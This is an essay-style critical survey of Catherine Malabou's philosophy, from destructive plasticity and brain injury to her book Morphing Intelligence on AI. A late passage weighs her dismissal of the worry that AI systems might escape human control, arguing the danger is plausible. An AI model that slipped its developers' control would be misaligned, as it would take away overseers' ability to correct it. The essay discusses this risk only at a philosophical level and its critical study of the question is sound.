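In her 2004 book, Malabou describes explosions that are creative. She writes about orphans from Romanian institutions who recovered after foster families took them in, and says that the formation of every identity is a kind of resilience. Three years later, in *Les nouveaux blessés*, translated as *The New Wounded* (2012), she turned to people who do not recover, including patients with brain lesions or Alzheimer's disease and victims of what she calls social and political trauma.

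Malabou thinks psychoanalysis has no place for people whose personality changes after a brain injury. Freud explained psychic suffering through a person's history of love, hatred and inner conflict. An outside shock mattered to him chiefly through its effect on that history, and he observed that a physical wound received at the same time as the shock usually made a neurosis less likely. He also believed that the earliest stages of mental life never disappear, so he saw mental illness as a return to one of them. But these patients may not be returning to anything, and there may be no conflict for an analyst to uncover.

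Malabou sees the same omission in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), where Freud introduced the death drive, a tendency of living things to return to a lifeless state. As she explained to Ruda and Hamza, Freud calls the life drives, which create forms, plastic, but describes the death drive as a kind of elasticity that only lets matter return to its earlier state. She objects that if every form belongs to life and pleasure, Freud cannot show that anything lies beyond the pleasure principle. She argues that destruction must be able to create a form of its own, and calls this ability destructive plasticity.

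Her account of Freud's motives is less reliable. She told Grau and Zahm that he abandoned neurology and decided that the psyche had nothing to do with the brain. In 2007 she had given Vahanian a fairer version, taken from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, in which Freud thought the neurology of his day was too crude to join with psychoanalysis but did not oppose the attempt in principle.

One example is Damasio's patient Elliot, who had a brain tumour removed along with damaged tissue in his frontal lobes. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer plan his time or make sensible decisions, and he described the ruin of his life with hardly any emotion. Malabou quotes Damasio's remark that "Elliot was no longer Elliot". According to Smyth (2013), who reviewed *The New Wounded*, the classic case is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron bar through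 the head and supposedly became someone else. Smyth notes that the story may be more legend than fact. Gage later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile, which suggests he kept at least some self-control.

Elliot is the better case, but he kept his memories and could tell his own life story. He became someone else in his character and feelings, while a person with advanced Alzheimer's may lose the story as well. Putting both under one concept hides this difference. One could also ask whether damage gives such patients a new identity or only takes away parts of the old one. Malabou answers that a person who no longer cares about anything still lives in a definite way, which others can recognise and have to deal with. That seems right for Elliot but less so for the last stages of dementia.

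She goes too far when she extends the idea to trauma in general. She told Vahanian that every serious trauma, even one without physical injury, destroys something in the "emotional brain", which she located in the frontal cortex. The networks involved in emotion extend well beyond that area. Studies of people with post-traumatic stress disorder find average differences, such as a smaller hippocampus, but some of these may have existed before the trauma. These differences are also not lesions like Elliot's.

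The philosophical lesson Malabou draws doesn't depend on that claim. Heidegger had said that death is possible at every moment. She adds that surviving as somebody else is equally possible, and that everyone faces this risk, not just a few hospital patients. Her short essay *Ontology of the Accident* (2009) explores this possibility and extends it to ageing, since a person may grow old suddenly as well as gradually. She has compared such a change to Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, whose hero wakes up as an insect. The comparison is imperfect, because Kafka's hero goes on worrying about his job and his family, whereas Elliot's personality changed while he looked much the same.

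A reviewer in *Society and Space* asks how to treat people when it is hard to say which self needs care. If Malabou is right, therapy must do more than help them recover a buried past.

### Emmanuelli and Johnston

In the same year as the essay on accidents, Malabou published *La grande exclusion*, on homelessness, with Xavier Emmanuelli (1938–2025). Emmanuelli, an emergency doctor and former minister, had founded the Samu social, a Paris service that sends teams out to homeless people at night. He had already written about social exclusion in *La fracture sociale* (2002), with Clémentine Frémontier. The subject suited Malabou, who in 2004 had noted how similar the public images of homeless people and Alzheimer's patients were. The parallel is limited because a home can end homelessness, while nothing comparable can undo a lesion.

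Malabou wrote *Self and Emotional Life* (2013) with the American philosopher Adrian Johnston. According to a review, both ask what becomes of psychoanalysis and continental philosophy once these fields take account of research on the emotional brain. They wrote separate parts, and hers is *Go Wonder*. Descartes considered wonder the first of the passions, and Malabou defends him against his reputation for simply separating mind and body. She told Henricus that in his theory the passions unite the two through brain activity.

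Johnston and Malabou disagree over how much of Freud and his French successor Jacques Lacan can survive. Johnston thinks that psychoanalysis and neuroscience can enrich each other. In his part, "Misfelt Feelings", he takes up the old puzzle of how anyone can feel guilty without knowing it. He thinks people can misread what they feel, so that guilt might appear as a vague unease. An analyst would then still have something to interpret. Malabou is interested in people who have lost the capacity to be moved, even to wonder, and who have no hidden feeling to find. She thinks such cases call into question Freud's and Lacan's basic picture of emotional life.

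Malabou and Johnston have each chosen patients who suit their argument. Elliot's case shows that indifference can come from brain damage rather than from a defence against feeling, but it is not evidence about people with intact brains who feel uneasy and don't know why. The two remained on good terms. A reviewer of Johnston's *Adventures in Transcendental Materialism* counts Malabou among his "closest, though friendly rivals".

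### Kant and a "critical neurobiology"

In *Before Tomorrow* (2014), Malabou extends plasticity from the brain to the conditions of thought. Kant held that experience depends on basic concepts, such as cause, which do not come from experience. The philosopher Quentin Meillassoux objects that Kant asserted this structure without justifying it, and some neurobiologists regard it as knowledge that our ancestors acquired through evolution. To keep the structure without making it rigid, Malabou draws on a passage where Kant compares the origin of these concepts to epigenesis, the gradual development of an embryo whose form is not there from the start. On her reading, the concepts develop rather than being innate or learned, and Kant's later work on living things changes the meaning of his earlier theory. Kant qualified the comparison with "as it were", so he may have meant it only as an analogy.

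It also contains her most careful answer to the charge that she reduces mind and society to biology. In 2004 she had called herself "entirely materialist" and said that reducing the mental to the neuronal did not shock her. The mistake, she thought, was to forget that the scientific picture of the brain is also a political construction. In *Before Tomorrow* she calls for a "critique of neurobiological reason", which would study how a subject made of neurons perceives and relates to itself. She told Grau and Zahm that giving philosophy an organic foundation would be "very dangerous", and that "we have to build a critical neurobiology". But when they asked about the relation between psyche and brain, she came much closer to the position she was rejecting, saying that "everything comes from there" and that research on Vietnam veterans had shown the two to be one and the same.

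The two statements are compatible if she means that thought depends wholly on the brain, while descriptions of the brain always depend on people with interests and assumptions. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what a critical neurobiologist would do differently in the laboratory. Her most concrete proposal concerns training. She complained to Henricus that French medical students study for eleven years without a philosophy class, apart from a little ethics, and told Ruda and Hamza that leaving philosophy out of science departments was "definitely criminal". She was almost as critical of philosophers, many of whom, she said, didn't have "a single clue" about what had happened in neurobiology.

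## How artificial intelligence entered Malabou's work

Malabou first wrote about computers to contrast them with the brain. In her 2004 book on the brain, she argued that plasticity distinguishes it from a computer, because experience keeps reshaping the brain while a computer only carries out a programme. She withdrew this claim in another book in 2017.

The comparison she was attacking is older than the computer. Erkan's review *Morphing Intelligence*, which shares its title with the later book, traces it to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who likened the brain to a telephone exchange that merely connects perceptions to movements. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, later replaced the exchange with the computer. Malabou replied in 2004 that this "cybernetic metaphor" was also outdated, because a brain has some room to improvise that no programme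 allows. The contrast also supported her politics, since she saw the brain as able to resist, unlike a computer, which could only obey.

### Programme and promise

Three years later, in a July 2007 conversation with Vahanian, Malabou was already less sure. They discussed Derrida's harsh view that neurobiology could deal only with programmes, which settle in advance what will happen, and not with promises, which for him concern a future that nobody can calculate. Malabou said that this opposition needed deconstructing in turn, because it marked the limits of deconstruction.

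Malabou said that a machine can also promise, and she thought Pascal was the first to see this. Pascal tells a man who cannot believe in God to kneel and repeat his prayers mechanically, and says that God will then come. Malabou concluded that nobody can really draw a line between the mechanical and the messianic. She added that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett had shown that a computer may be called plastic.

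Pascal's example is about a person, though. It shows that mechanical behaviour can lead somewhere unforeseen, which is a fair reply to Derrida if a promise is only an opening onto an unknown future. But to give its word, a machine would have to understand an obligation and be able to break it, and the example doesn't show that a machine could do this. The passing remark about Dennett matters more for Malabou's later work, but the English translation of the 2004 book came out a year after that remark with the old contrast still in it.

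### The chip and the synthetic brain

In *Morphing Intelligence*, Malabou (2019) gives a different account of how her doubts began. She writes that soon after her book on the brain appeared, an article about a new IBM computer chip made her suspect that the book needed revising, "if not a complete rewrite". But IBM presented that chip in 2014, ten years after the book came out in French and seven years after her remark about Dennett, so she had probably known the objection for some time before the chip made it seem urgent.

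Malabou took up artificial intelligence in her three Wellek Lectures at Irvine, which she reworked into *Métamorphoses de l'intelligence* (2017), published in English as *Morphing Intelligence*. The book's acknowledgements date the lectures to May 2015, so Corral's date is correct, not Hänggi's 2014. Her article "L'intelligence des ordinateurs" ("The Intelligence of Computers") is also from 2015. The book's French subtitle, "What should we do with their blue brain?", plays on the title of her 2004 book, *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, and in the preface she tells readers to treat the new book as a critique of the earlier one.

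A team under Dharmendra Modha developed the chip, TrueNorth, in a project that IBM had begun with the US military in 2008. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart and move data between them. TrueNorth combined the two in 4,096 small cores that worked in parallel and only when needed, which saved much energy. Its 5.4 billion transistors did the work of a million simplified neurons and 256 million synapses. Malabou concluded that the chip is a synapse rather than an imitation of one, and that such chips can modify themselves.

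Her own source contradicts the second claim. She quotes Modha as saying that his team hoped to add synaptic plasticity to a later generation of chips, which could then learn while in use. TrueNorth was a poor example of a plastic machine because it could not do this. Engineers trained a network on other computers and loaded the finished connections onto the chip. Intel's Loihi chip of 2017 could change some of its own connections. IBM's NorthPole (2023), by contrast, runs trained networks efficiently but cannot train them.

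Malabou's other example was the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005. His team set out to rebuild a brain, cell by cell, on an IBM supercomputer, starting with a column of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a rat. Malabou reports that the team completed its first artificial column in 2008 and a hundred columns in 2011, and that a whole human brain was due in 2023. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme financed mainly by the European Union, took up the same goal in 2013. She also mentions that nearly eight hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter in July 2014 protesting against high costs, centralised management and unconvincing results.

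Neither project produced a simulated human brain. In 2015 Markram's group published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, leaving brain atlases and shared computing tools, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Malabou would have learned less than she supposed even from a complete success, because Markram wanted to understand the brain by reconstructing it, and a simulated piece of rat cortex doesn't perform tasks such as translation or chess.

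Malabou says Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) gave her the same shock as the chip. In the film, a lonely man falls in love with an operating system that develops feelings of its own and eventually leaves him. Because the film is fiction, the comparison suggests that she was responding as much to what seemed about to happen as to what engineers had built.

### Three stages of intelligence

Malabou places these machines in a history of the concept of intelligence, which she divides into three "metamorphoses". In the first, scientists treat intelligence as a quantity that people inherit. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, argued in 1869 that genius is inborn, and looked for signs of it in eyesight, grip strength and reaction time. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their scale of intelligence in France in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed help. But American psychologists then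 treated the scores as a measure of innate ability, and geneticists later looked in vain for a gene for intelligence.

French philosophers, led by Bergson, responded by defending "intellect", which no test can measure, against "intelligence". Malabou compares this defence to the *testudo*, a formation of Roman soldiers with locked shields. She thinks the defence has become useless, because philosophers who only react to biology and technology learn nothing from either.

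The second stage is epigenetic. Much of the brain's wiring depends on habit, experience and education, since genes do not fix it in detail. Malabou finds a similar idea in the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described intelligence as a balance that a growing child keeps losing and restoring. She believes computing went through its own "epigenetic revolution" with synaptic chips.

The third stage, which she says is still to come, is automatic intelligence. An automatism is a movement made without thought, but the Greek *automatos* means something that moves by itself, spontaneously. Malabou uses the American philosopher John Dewey to connect the two meanings. For Dewey, intelligence begins when a habit stops working. Someone senses a problem, defines it, thinks of a solution, reasons it through and tests it. A successful solution can become a new habit. Solving problems is itself a habit,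 so intelligence is an automatism that can interrupt its own routine.

The historian David Bates showed Malabou how to apply the idea of plasticity to machines, and she thanks him for her "conversion". Bates found that the founders of cybernetics were interested in the brain's ability to reorganise itself after an injury, a property she had reserved for living things. In 1943 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was reading William James and imagining a machine whose organisation would change whenever it broke. After each break, it might find a new balance or break again. Alan Turing wrote that intelligence is a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation.

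Malabou writes that she was "indeed mistaken" in 2004 to set the plastic brain against the machine. She now thinks that in doing so she was standing in the *testudo* herself.

### What the argument needs from the hardware

She could have reached the same conclusion without TrueNorth or Blue Brain. Today's leading AI systems run on processors that are not modelled on the brain, but they are neural networks, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target, adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This is enough to refute the claim of 2004, since the network's final structure comes from its training material and is not written by a programmer. Calling this a mere simulation of learning makes little difference, because a network that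 has "simulated" learning French can translate French.

Malabou's stronger claim, that the brain and the machine have the same structure, does depend on the hardware. She writes of their "structural identity" and of a perfect simulation of the human brain. The progress of trained networks gives this claim little support, because engineers made that progress without copying the brain in any detail.

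It is harder to say whether a trained network is plastic in Malabou's full sense, because the network would also have to give form and resist being reshaped at will. In most systems now in use, the connections stop changing when training ends, and the model adapts to a user only through the text it receives. In this respect, it is closer to her carved marble than to a living brain. If engineers train a finished model further, it can lose old skills and take on very different behaviour, which looks more like flexibility than plasticity. However, recent models that work through a problem in writing often drop a failing approach and try another. This fits Dewey's description of intelligence well and resembles the interrupted automatism that interested Bates. But developers choose the training goals, whereas Malabou's plastic subject takes part in forming itself.

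Malabou herself turned to neural networks in an April 2018 postscript to the English edition. She says that recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, produce their own rules by repeating loops. This confuses looping with learning. Loops let a network use its earlier states, but it learns because training changes its connections, and networks without loops learn too. Her broader point, that these systems acquire rules nobody programmed, is correct.

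### Democracy and the fourth blow

Malabou also takes her politics from Dewey. If being intelligent means seeing a problem from many sides, then intelligence belongs to no one and grows when people share it. Dewey called a society organised on this principle an "experimental democracy", and wanted schools to prepare for it by working as cooperative communities. In her third chapter, Malabou hopes that computer networks can extend the idea, but she knows that they may do the opposite. She says that online courses often add to inequality, and quotes the philosopher Jacques Rancière's warning that a system of domination produces only its own kind of collective intelligence.

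The book's conclusion is less hopeful. Malabou turns to *mètis*, the Greek word for the cunning of the fox and the octopus, and admits that the third stage may prove to be "a barely disguised version of the first".

After the French edition came out, she discussed it on television in Malabou, Deloche and Lefay's *Alain Deloche et Catherine Malabou* (2017) and spoke at public forums on AI. She found people more frightened than she had realised. They asked whether machines would make their own decisions and end humanity, and she wrote the postscript partly in reply. Malabou answers that these are the wrong questions, because the danger comes from the people who control the machines. One of her examples is Elon Musk, who warned of disaster while promoting AI and founding a company to connect brains to computers.

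Malabou distinguishes two ways of losing control. In the first, machines free themselves from human control, which she calls science fiction "that makes no sense if one thinks about it". In the second, which she recommends, people willingly give up the drive to dominate, and technology companies replace hierarchy and secrecy with shared decisions.

Malabou never explains why the first worry makes no sense. Musk's motives don't settle whether the danger he describes is real. Her account of AI makes that danger more plausible, since the makers of a machine that forms its own rules cannot be sure what it will do. The two worries are also compatible, because companies that compete for power may well release systems they do not fully control.

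Malabou is more concrete about regulation. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a text on robotics that proposed a European agency for robotics and AI and a code of conduct for engineers. Malabou approves of the text, but wants to go further and consult citizens directly on matters such as taxation, employment and a universal income. She summarises her position as "Regulate to leave us free". She doesn't say who would organise these consultations, or what would happen if a company ignored the result.

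The postscript ends with Freud, who said that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the ego is not master in its own house. Malabou calls AI the fourth blow, because a simulation of intelligence now exceeds the original. The comparison is inexact, because Freud's examples were discoveries of something that had always been true, whereas people made AI and might just as well be proud of it. It works better if AI also shows that human intelligence was automatic all along, so the fourth blow depends on the argument she makes with Dewey and Bates.

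### What the reviewers said

Fournier (2018), in *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, a review for the French site La Vie des idées, praises Malabou for bringing biology and the social sciences together, but thinks she believes the promises of AI too easily. In his view, these promises serve a neoliberal demand for performance, and she neglects problems such as the privacy of personal data and the growing role of medicine in daily life. The French edition he reviewed lacks the postscript in which she discusses Facebook's power and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. She has no comparable answer on medicine. Her account of the chips supports his complaint that she trusts AI's promises too easily, though she did report the protest against the brain simulations.

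Fournier also objects that epigenetics can be as deterministic as genetics. This is a good point against anyone who treats epigenetics as a source of freedom, since a child whose mother went hungry during pregnancy did not choose the effects. Malabou partly anticipates this objection when she draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that a brain open to influence is also open to power, which can train people to obey without orders.

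Publishers Weekly's 2018 review of *Morphing Intelligence* was harsher, calling the book directionless and its ideas for educational reform vague. The charge of vagueness is fair, but the reviewer's example, the "neurohumanities", is a bad one. The neurohumanities apply brain research to literature and the arts, and Malabou approaches this existing trend with suspicion. She describes a lecture at the Collège de France in which the pianist Jérôme Ducros attacked atonal music. She objects that his supporters appealed to the brain to justify a matter of taste, and argues that a plastic brain is not made for any one style.

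Erkan raises no real objection and goes further than Malabou, crediting her with extending a creative "subjectivity" to machine intelligence, although Malabou writes that "subjective" machines have yet to be invented. Erkan also says Malabou calls for the public to vote on laws about algorithms, while the postscript refers more loosely to consultation and participation.

### Anarchism, money and recent statements

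Malabou did not see herself as a philosopher of technology, even after writing a book on AI. When Ruda and Hamza asked her in 2018 to map current philosophy, she placed herself on a "biological path" and put AI under a separate heading, the "philosophy of the technopole", with thinkers such as Bernard Stiegler and Nick Land.

Malabou's next large subject was anarchism, which Ramos calls the latest variation on plasticity. Ramos says *Au voleur!* (2022) demands a new philosophical account of anarchy. Malabou had already moved in this direction in her 2018 postscript, where she asked technology companies to replace hierarchy with "horizontal" government. But she still relied on parliaments and a European agency to regulate AI, which fits poorly with anarchism.

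Ramos also lists cryptocurrency among her subjects. In the postscript she had quoted a digital strategist, Frédéric Charles, who contrasted the centralised power of social networks with blockchain, the shared record of transactions on which cryptocurrencies run. She has also written about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Her article "Earning to give" (2020) takes its title from the movement's phrase for choosing a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Another article on effective altruism appeared in the journal *Telos* in 2022.

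Since 2023 Malabou has said little in public about AI that is easy to trace. She was the guest on the Crisis and Critique Podcast episode *Philosophy and its Other Scene(s)* (7 March 2024), which lists AI among its topics. The 2018 postscript remains her clearest known statement on AI risk and regulation. In it she does not mention alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and no later statement by her on alignment is known.
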